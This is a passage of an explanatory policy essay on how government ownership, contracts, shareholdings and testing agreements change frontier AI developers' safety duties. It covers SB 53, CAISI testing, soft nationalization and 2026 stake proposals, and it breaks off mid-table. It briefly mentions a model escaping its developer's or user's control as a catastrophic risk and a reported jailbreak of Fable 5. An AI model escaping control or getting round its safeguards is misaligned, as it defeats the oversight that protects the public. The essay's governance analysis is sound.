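# How State Ownership or Sponsorship Changes the Safety Obligations of Frontier AI Developers

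## Kinds of state tie and kinds of safety obligation

A frontier AI developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, but some governments test models before release, some buy them for their armed forces, and some hold shares in developers or run their own laboratories. These are all state ties, meaning links that give a government information about a developer, a financial stake in it, or power over it.

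A government is normally separate from the companies it regulates. State ties complicate safety because a government that is also a company's customer or owner may write the safety rules, profit from the work and decide whether to punish a breach. Researchers disagree about the result. Some expect public ownership or control to make developers more accountable, since governments answer to voters and courts. Others expect it to weaken outside checks, since governments are good at shielding their own projects. A third view is that ownership matters less than whether someone independent can inspect the work. All three claims depend on which kind of state tie and which safety duty is meant.

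### Frontier developers and serious risks

California and New York both identify frontier developers by the computing power used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the total includes later fine-tuning. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

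New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and comes into force on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A government laboratory with modest hardware and good methods might train a model that meets this test but falls below 10^26 operations. California's lawmakers seem to have expected such problems, because SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

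A safety obligation is a duty to assess, reduce, report or pay for serious risks from a model. SB 53 gives one measure of "serious" by defining a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", which matters a good deal for developers with federal customers.

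### Where safety obligations come from

Statute is the most visible source of safety obligations. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the Office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The law mostly requires developers to plan and disclose. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before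 release.

Contracts create duties that normally only the parties can enforce. A defence ministry can write testing, security or reporting requirements into a purchase, and a developer can write in limits on what the customer may do with the model. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make more use of contracts by requiring external audits as a condition of public procurement, with the strictest terms for health and defence. Contracts can also reduce a developer's duties. SB 53, a state safety law, does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a federal agency and a company could in principle agree terms that displace part of it.

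Liability applies after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying damages gives a developer a reason to be careful beforehand, even where no statute mentions the risk. In a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. SB 53 leaves such claims intact. Another California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme of state-credentialed auditors, and Moses notes that a completed audit under it is relevant to a later lawsuit but does not decide it. Governments are often immune from negligence claims, so whether a claim succeeds can depend as much on who the defendant is as on what went wrong.

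Public law binds organizations because they are part of the government, so it mostly doesn't apply to private companies. In the United States, it includes constitutional limits on searches and on punishing speech, the Administrative Procedure Act's requirement that agencies act on reasons a court can review, and the public's right to request federal records. A developer that becomes a public agency therefore takes on obligations that its private competitors don't have, though secrecy exemptions weaken these obligations in the areas where governments most want advanced AI. How much public law applies to state-owned companies varies by country.

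The last source is the developer's own safety framework, a published document that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, requires stronger controls for models with high capability in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, or AI self-improvement. Such frameworks began as voluntary promises, but under SB 53 a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework now risks the same civil penalty as one that hides an incident. The developer can still change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anyone with influence over the developer, including a government, could therefore weaken its legal obligations without changing the law.

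### State ties from weakest to strongest

A purely private developer has no government shareholder, contract or testing agreement. Examples have become hard to find among the leading firms. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, came close when it raised money from private investors in 2025. It had no product to sell to a government and had announced no testing agreement with one. It had also released no model, so outsiders could not tell whether it had crossed the 10^26 line. A government can learn about such a developer from legally required disclosures, the press and its own intelligence services.

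Voluntary testing agreements give officials more information about a model before its release, but no right to stop the release. On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the government can evaluate models before and after public release, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

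A government gains bargaining power over a state-contracted developer. The US Defense Department, for example, awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. A customer of that size can ask for special versions, secure facilities and a say over terms of use, and it can threaten to buy elsewhere. The developer has some leverage too, because a military that has built its work around one model cannot replace it quickly. Both sides pressed their positions hard in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

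Subsidies and minority shareholdings give the state a financial tie to the developer. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, has invested in the Paris-based developer Mistral. A shareholder can expect part of the profits and usually some votes, but it can also hold a financial interest with very little control. When the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, for example, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. For safety, this is an odd arrangement, because the state gains when the company sells more but has no new means of slowing it down.

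A majority owner can choose the directors and, through them, replace the management. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain, an AI company it controls, in 2025. Humain's business includes the Arabic-language ALLaM models. The government still has to act through a board, whose directors may have separate duties under company law.

The strongest state tie is direct command. In a public agency, officials instruct government employees. In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site and a company or university runs it. For example, the US Department of Energy owns Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and a company belonging to the University of Chicago manages it. The department sets the mission and controls the budget, while the contractor employs most of the staff. Argonne researchers have been training a family of scientific models called AuroraGPT.

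The models that Humain and Argonne had publicly described by 2025 fell well short of 10^26 operations. Most evidence about how a state-owned frontier developer would behave therefore has to come from smaller AI projects or other industries, so claims about that behavior should be tentative.

The ordering also ranks formal ties, which are an imperfect guide to a state's power over a developer. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how Chinese authorities steer private developers through model registration, cybersecurity reviews, the allocation of computing power and informal guidance. With these tools, Beijing has little need to buy shares. A privately owned developer in China may well take more direction from its government than Mistral takes from Bpifrance.

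### Who owns, who directs and who checks

Owning an AI developer, directing it and checking its work are three separate jobs, though people arguing about nationalization often treat them as one. The owner holds the shares and takes the profit. The director decides what the developer builds and releases, and for whom. The checker finds out whether the work is safe and whether the developer has kept its promises. The founders of a small private company with no outside scrutiny may do all three jobs, but in most other cases different people or institutions do them, and a change in one need not bring a change in the others.

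A state can control who uses a company's model without owning shares in the company. In June 2026, the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, although private investors owned the company and the government held no shares. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, a more tightly held system. According to Anthropic, officials believed they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The company held that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

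A different party did the checking. Public reports, as summarised by The Cairo Review, suggest that Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, first alerted officials to the possible weakness. Its parent company, Amazon, was also a large investor in Anthropic. Much of the episode remains classified or in dispute, including how serious the flaw was. The roles are clearer: the owners were private, the government took temporary direction, and a business partner with money at stake gave the warning. Nobody had settled in advance who should decide such a case. The Cairo Review concludes that authority has replaced ownership as the main point of dispute, which is a fair reading on this evidence.

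### Self-assessment, government evaluation and external audit

SB 53 is based on self-assessment, in which the developer examines its own models and reports the result. A sensible reason for this is that the companies have most of the expertise and all of the access. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the arrangement as a first step, in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies then verify the companies' claims. They also think California needs stronger evaluation capacity. Without it, the state receives many reports but has few ways to check whether they are accurate.

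In government evaluation, public officials or people working for them do the testing. The United States has two overlapping versions of this. CAISI, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026, leads unclassified evaluations. According to NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it focuses on demonstrable risks such as cyberattack, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

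The second version is classified. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities, under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they go to selected outside partners. A model that meets the secret threshold is called a "covered frontier model".

The order gives the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, a role in setting the standard and the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can then catch errors. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so outsiders could not study the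 rules either.

Government evaluators also have superiors. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former officials who said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared that politics would influence its findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it money and attention. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Both the fear and the official explanation may be right. Even a competent, well-connected evaluator can lack the freedom to publish an unwelcome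 result.

External audit means examination by a body that neither the developer nor its owner controls. Brundage and colleagues describe the full version as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. It covers more than most model testing. A government evaluator may test only what a model can do in a laboratory, while an auditor would also interview staff and read internal records to examine how the company protects its models from theft, how it uses unreleased systems internally and how its managers make safety decisions.

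The same paper sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors get more access and look at the whole organisation. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, so today's audits can catch honest mistakes more reliably than deliberate deception.

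Few developers have to undergo an audit. Moses finds no audit requirement in California, where the criteria for SB 813's voluntary auditors are not due until May 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's legislators considered third-party audits but dropped them from the final RAISE Act.

State ties change how much weight each kind of assessment deserves. When the Commerce Department tests a privately owned model, the tester and the owner are separate. If the federal government owned the developer, the same test would be closer to self-assessment, because the government would be both tester and owner.

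The Federation's proposed remedy for the secret benchmarks runs into this difficulty. It would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards because they take no money from AI developers. This would make assessment more independent for a private developer, but much less so for a state-owned one, since the centres work under contract to the Defense Department and federal agencies would keep the final decision. Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors free of political as well as commercial influence, and political independence becomes harder to achieve as the state's stake grows.

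### Soft nationalization

Nationalization ordinarily means that a government takes private assets into public ownership. In 2024 two AI governance researchers proposed a different model for the United States, called soft nationalization, in which the government progressively increases its control over frontier AI developers through successive policy measures. These measures ranged from monitoring and security rules to limits on customers, vetting of staff and the purchase of shares. The researchers expected national security concerns to drive the process. They expected full public ownership to remain a last resort because the companies are enormous, their AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business, and a takeover might cause the country to lose its technical lead.

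Events since then have followed the early part of that path. Five leading developers have agreed to government testing, an executive order has set up access before release, and the Fable 5 restriction went beyond gathering information by limiting who could use a model. The Cairo Review describes soft nationalization as already under way and predicts that it will proceed in stages. The government first gains visibility into developers' work, then permits some training and releases only under certain conditions, and finally integrates developers into defence and intelligence work. President Trump has also shown interest in public shareholdings in AI companies, though as of mid-2026 that was still an idea.

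The 2024 account does not match events in some respects. It described a government choosing among policy levers with some deliberation, but the government's handling of Fable 5 looked more like several agencies improvising at once. The Cairo Review predicts that such crises will bring more change than legislation. Much of the government's apparatus is also weaker than the word "control" implies. Executive Order 14409 rejects licensing, and in September 2026 Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", with no public account of how officials would monitor it. CAISI's budget is smaller than one would expect if the government intended to run the industry.

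Critics of the idea immediately argued that the practical obstacles to a takeover look large only while officials regard AI as an ordinary technology. They said a government that came to believe superintelligence was near and dangerous would get around the legal and financial difficulties, and the result might be full nationalization or something hard to distinguish from it. The idea's 2024 proponents conceded that this was possible, but replied that political systems move slowly and that several years of partial measures would probably come first. Partial measures have since come, but they do not show how far the process will go.

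## The case for public ownership and government control

People argue for public ownership of frontier AI developers on two different grounds. Some make the democratic argument that developers of a technology that may change everyone's life should answer to voters as well as shareholders. Others argue that only a state has the capacity to keep the most dangerous models out of a rival's hands or call off a race to build them. The two groups are awkward allies because some people in the first deeply distrust the security services, which the second would put in charge.

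### Ownership as democratic control

Senator Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is a public resource, comparable to Norway's oil, because developers built their models from books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying anyone. He concludes that the public should share in the profits. He also wants the public to share in the decisions, because systems smarter than people might one day act independently, with catastrophic results. Under his proposal, the federal government would use its votes as an owner to block corporate decisions that hurt citizens.

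The government's claim to a share of AI companies' profits needs a different justification from its claim to votes. If the problem is that companies used other people's work without paying, a tax or royalty would compensate for that without giving the government any votes. The case for votes rests on AI's dangers. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, quotes him as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", and he has a real point about how ownership differs from regulation. A regulator can usually act only when a company breaks a rule, and few rules yet govern what a frontier model must be like before release. An owner with enough votes can elect directors who will stop a lawful release because they think it unwise.

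In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author, Nathan E. Sanders, propose turning both companies into federal agencies. They point out that people who feared reckless corporate development of AI founded both companies, and that market incentives then turned the companies into what their founders had feared. They think the staff and products are good but the system is at fault, and that public ownership would change the incentives.

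They would split each company in two. A public body resembling a national laboratory would build the models, under congressional oversight and with pay closer to civil service rates. The data centres would work like electricity or water utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what they could charge.

The most interesting safety argument for public ownership is that a public owner could show restraint. In Schneier and Sanders's account, private developers compete through ever larger training runs to feed investor hype, while a public agency could limit those runs according to their costs and benefits. It could also build useful tools instead of pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all mental work. Regulators cannot order either change under a statute that mostly requires planning and disclosure.

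However, the proposal applies only if financial markets reject the companies, which had not happened by early December 2026. A developer whose models were both dangerous and very profitable would stay private, even though an owner with motives other than profit would matter most in that case. Lower pay is also a problem. Schneier and Sanders accept that some staff would leave, but any surviving private laboratories would presumably want to hire the safety researchers first.

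Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker defend public shareholdings more generally in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026). They ask whether the public will get "any meaningful say" in how a handful of companies remake work and public discourse. They note that European public bodies own all or part of Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel with little controversy, but they object that the Trump administration acquired stakes in more than two dozen companies with little or no public debate. Their objection applies to the whole democratic case for public ownership, because a president can acquire shares in the public's name without the public having decided anything. The shares are democratic only if voters or their representatives can direct how officials use them.

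In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take the AI companies without paying their owners. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and regards control of it as a question of sovereignty. His evidence includes a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and another employee who resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Ackerman argues that outsiders cannot see into the laboratories, so they cannot tell whether such warnings describe a real danger or inflate a bubble. That is a strong argument for inspection, which does not always require a change of owner.

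Ackerman is less fair about a draft federal bill that Anthropic supports. The bill would let regulators block models that threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and he reads this as permission for AI to harm up to 50 people. California's SB 53 has a similar threshold, which determines when special duties apply but does not make smaller harms lawful.

Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. The Act lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate scarce materials, but its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. The Fifth Amendment also requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Confiscation without compensation would therefore need a new statute and would still conflict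 with the Constitution.

### The shareholding proposals of 2026

President Trump and OpenAI have discussed a much more limited form of public ownership. On 5 June 2026 Trump described a concept in which the public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had been discussing it with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares, and a fund would pass the returns to American households.

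In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government a 5% stake, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, so the stake would be worth more than $42 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said the plan was for other developers to hand over similar stakes.

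Reports of the offer mention no voting rights or board seats. Even with ordinary voting rights, a 5% stake would be far too small to elect a director against the wishes of the other shareholders. At Intel, the nearest precedent, the government is the largest shareholder but has no board seat, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

A 5% stake would thus distribute money without changing who controls the company. It might even make officials less willing to hold back a profitable model, a conflict of interest that Axios also points out. The government also doesn't need shares to influence releases. Officials had just delayed one of OpenAI's models without owning any of the company, as the title of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* indicates.

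Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would give the government much more power. It would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in newly issued shares, giving the Treasury 50% of every class of stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, halving each existing holder's percentage. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing hardware or advanced robotics. For AI services, the bill counts models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

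A new seven-member commission inside the Treasury would cast all the votes. The president would appoint its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes one seat as reserved for AI safety expertise, but the bill itself calls only for experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. A former product manager could therefore qualify after two years away from the industry.

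The commission would put its own representatives on each company's board. In his article, Sanders promised the government "equal representation", but under the bill the commission would seek as many seats as its shares allow, which may not be an equal number. With half the votes, it could block a shareholder resolution but could not pass one if every other shareholder opposed it. Many small shareholders never vote, though, so the commission might win most contested seats. Because the tax takes half of every class of shares, it would probably also dilute the special shares through which a trust helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic created that arrangement to protect its safety mission.

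The provision that bears most directly on safety changes these directors' duties. Company law normally requires directors to serve the company and its shareholders. Under the bill, the government's representatives would have to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit, and nobody could sue them for doing so. The bill does not rank these goals, so one director could cite public safety in voting to delay a dangerous model while another cited solvency in voting to release it.

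Another clause of the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rival companies. This limits what it could do about a race between developers, even as a shareholder with half of every leading company. It could urge OpenAI and Anthropic separately to be cautious, but a joint pause would invite a legal challenge.

The bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). BillTrack50's legislative tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, showed that in August the bill still had only one sponsor and remained in the Senate Finance Committee. Unless enacted, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

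Altman told the senator that he accepts some public ownership in principle, but not a 50% stake. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* warns that a voluntary scheme could co-opt the idea of public ownership. The warning is reasonable, since a company that donates its shares can choose to donate non-voting shares.

### Security, capacity and the race

The best-known version of the argument from capacity is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he thought it should. He reasoned that if AI far beyond human ability brings decisive military power, whoever runs the leading company holds power that democracies normally entrust to elected leaders, and he thought it absurd to leave such a weapon to a start-up. A chief executive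 answers to a board, whereas a president commands the armed forces within limits set by a constitution, courts and a legislature.

Aschenbrenner also doubted that a start-up could protect its model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model. He argued that AI companies protected their weights about as well as ordinary technology firms do, which would not stop Chinese intelligence. Proper protection would require data centres cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, with security-cleared staff working in secure rooms. He did not believe companies could do this without the government.

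*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, offered some support for this argument. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights and described five levels of security, the highest of which would withstand the most determined operations by the most capable states. Nobody could yet achieve that level, and Nevo and colleagues expected developers to need help from the national security community to reach it.

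A government can give that help without buying the company, by vetting staff, sharing intelligence and guarding buildings under contract. Governments also lose their own secrets. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) counts 159 successful intrusions into the US Department of Energy between 2010 and 2014. It also reports that in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. Soviet spies obtained the bomb design from the Manhattan Project. This supports a weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's: private developers probably cannot protect their weights from a major power on their own, and a state might also fail.

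Another argument for state control is that it could reduce the pressure to race. Competing companies hurry partly because each expects the others to hurry. A single national project would have no domestic rival, and if it were well ahead of foreign ones, it could use some of its lead to make its systems safe. A government can also negotiate limits with other governments and inspect for compliance, which no company can do. This argument bears more directly on catastrophic risk than the others do, because even a conscientious private developer may feel unable to stop alone.

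State control can slow the AI race only if the state wants to slow down. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, instead recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and top priority for their supplies, but attached no safety duty to either measure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warned that rivals would respond to such a project with hostile countermeasures, so it could speed up the race that state control is supposed to slow.

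The commission's companies would also have stayed privately owned. Aschenbrenner did not expect a formal takeover, and thought the relationship might resemble the one between the Defense Department and Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The argument from capacity therefore mainly supports government control rather than ownership. The Pentagon has since claimed final authority over how it uses the models it buys, without owning a developer.

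Two Senate proposals mention nationalization as something for officials to study. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one of them, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not release a model without complying, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for violations.

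The programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". This wording would not itself nationalize anything, but it would have the department plan for public ownership before a crisis. It treats public ownership as a response to danger, not to bankruptcy as Schneier and Sanders do. Senator Marsha Blackburn's much larger discussion draft of March 2026 would also have the department study nationalizing AI laboratories, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which opposes it.

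The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's compulsory testing would apply to developers whether or not the government owned them. A statute like this could provide much of what advocates want from ownership, including access to the model and a way to stop its release.

### Duties that come with ownership

In the United States, the most important public-law duties that state ownership can add come from the Constitution. A private developer may generally ban a user for their political opinions, but a government body that did so would have to justify the ban under the First Amendment. The amendment would also give the body's employees some protection if they spoke publicly, as citizens, about a dangerous model.

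The courts decide whether a corporation counts as government mainly through *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, a Supreme Court case of 1995. Michael Lebron, an artist, wanted to put a political advertisement on a giant billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station, and Amtrak, the national passenger railway, refused it. The statute that created Amtrak declared that it was not a government agency. The Court held that Congress could not escape the Constitution by attaching a label. A corporation is part of the government for these purposes when the government:

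- creates it by special law,
- does so to further governmental objectives, and
- keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

A company under government control may not count as a government actor unless that control is permanent. In 2008 a federal regulator took control of Fannie Mae, a failing mortgage company, and the Treasury acquired the right to buy 79.9% of its ordinary shares. In 2017 a federal appeals court nevertheless held that Fannie Mae was not a government actor, because the regulator's control was meant to be temporary. The kind of rescue that Schneier and Sanders imagine could have the same result if Congress called it temporary.

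The Freedom of Information Act applies to government corporations and government-controlled corporations. A journalist could ask a developer of either kind for its incident logs or test results, though the exemptions for classified material and trade secrets might cover most of them. Federal funding alone does not bring a private organization under the Act. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court declined to treat a federally funded research group as an agency without something close to day-to-day government supervision.

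Congress can question the head of a private company, but it can supervise a public one more regularly by setting its budget and confirming its senior appointments. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 also requires the corporations it covers to report to Congress each year and undergo audits. These audits examine finances, however, and the Act does not require model testing.

International standards add duties for the state as owner. Principle 4 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, from 2011, says that states should take additional steps to prevent abuses by companies they own or control, or that receive substantial state support, including, where appropriate, requiring those companies to investigate their own effects on human rights. In its guidelines on state-owned enterprises, revised in 2024, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks governments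 to separate their role as owner from their role as regulator, to hold state companies to the same laws as private ones, and to require good disclosure and independent external audits of the companies' accounts. Neither text is legally binding, but critics can hold a government to the standards they set.

A 5% government shareholding in OpenAI would trigger almost none of these obligations. OpenAI would clearly fail the *Lebron* test because Congress did not create the company and the government would appoint no directors. Because the government would not control OpenAI, the company would not become an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, although the public could request the Treasury's own files about the shares. The OECD guidelines also depend on control. Principle 4 might conceivably apply if a court or campaigner treated a small holding as ownership, but it would directly cover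 only the government's conduct, not OpenAI's.

A national AI laboratory would meet every part of the *Lebron* test if Congress chartered it as a corporation, the federal government owned all of it and the president appointed its board. The Constitution would then limit how the laboratory treated users and staff, records law would apply, and Congress could put it under the 1945 Act. If it sold its models commercially, the OECD guidelines would cover it too.

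Full government ownership of a lab does not always make its operator part of the government for constitutional purposes. The company that runs Argonne for the government would probably fail the *Lebron* test, because no special law created it and the government does not appoint its directors. Under Energy Department rules, the public can still request a contractor's records if the contract makes them government property, subject to the usual exemptions.

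The Sanders bill would create a stranger split between the commission and the developers. The new commission would be a federal body, bound by the Constitution and required to publish its votes at least quarterly. The developers would still be privately founded companies, with the government holding exactly half the shares and no guaranteed majority on the board, so they would probably also fail the *Lebron* test. Citizens could learn how the commission voted on delaying a model, but they would have no new right to see the test results behind the vote.

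## The case that state ties weaken outside checks

Critics of state ties think that a government weakens several checks on an AI developer at once when it becomes the developer's customer, shareholder or owner. Regulators can fine a private developer, injured people can sue it, and customers can leave. Rivals can look for faults in its models, journalists can publish leaks, and its own engineers can resign. Any of these checks may fail, but they are hard to defeat together because no single authority controls them all.

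Critics who argue that state ties weaken outside checks agree on little else. Some want the government to leave AI companies mostly alone, while others want much tighter regulation and worry about what happens when the regulator and the developer become one organization.

### Capture and political favour

Adam Thierer makes the free-market version of the argument in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes small government shareholdings as well as full ownership, because both would require officials to decide which companies, technical approaches and uses of AI deserve support. If a single office makes those choices, its mistakes affect everyone, whereas in a market many companies choose separately and a mistake mostly hurts the company that made it.

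Thierer writes mainly about innovation, but his reasoning also applies to safety research, where nobody yet knows which methods of controlling advanced AI will work. It applies less well to accidents, because companies in a market learn from failures after they happen, and a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would hurt far more people than just its developer's shareholders.

Thierer also warns of capture, in which officials come to protect the industry they oversee. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually confuses the public's interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares, and Kahn decided that the only solution was to abolish the board. Thierer expects AI companies under government protection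 to compete for officials' favour and then use it to shut out newcomers.

In the airline example, the board owned no airlines, so its failure is evidence against close economic regulation as much as against state ownership. Congress also left air safety with a separate agency when it closed the board. But Kahn's reasoning applies to a government shareholder too. If regulators protect an industry merely because they feel responsible for it, a financial stake gives them another reason to do so.

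Thierer also cites OECD research on political interference in state-owned companies, which found "unclear lines of responsibility" and weak accountability. At an AI developer, a minister might press managers to release a model early without giving a written order that investigators could later find.

Thierer also worries about speech. He expects officials to pressure AI companies over what their models say, much as the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Brendan Carr, has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. People use these models to learn about the world, including what their government is doing, so such pressure could weaken public scrutiny more widely. But the broadcasters Carr threatened are private, so officials can apply this kind of pressure without owning shares in a company.

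Mike Masnick, founder of the technology news site Techdirt, objects more narrowly to an arrangement in which the president can both punish a company and collect from it. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026), he describes the proposed OpenAI stake as President Trump "demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". He asks how the money would reach the public and who would bear the loss if AI share prices fell. He is open to spreading AI's wealth in some more careful way.

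If Masnick is right, a developer might in effect be paying for leniency, including on safety. There is little public evidence of such an exchange. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman had pitched the idea to officials himself, which fits poorly with a simple demand from the president.

At least one developer, Anthropic, however, seems to have got relief from export controls without offering the government shares. On 1 July 2026 the Commerce Department lifted controls that it had imposed on the company's latest models a few days earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that the company had not talked to the White House about a stake. Companies may also make concessions that outsiders never see.

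### What happens to each check

The effect of a state tie depends on both the type of tie and the outside check involved. For a developer tied to the US federal government, the critics' argument is roughly as follows.

| Check | Government contract | Minority shareholding | Full ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Federal regulators work for the developer's customer | They work for a shareholder, which may lose money if they delay a release | They oversee another part of their own government |
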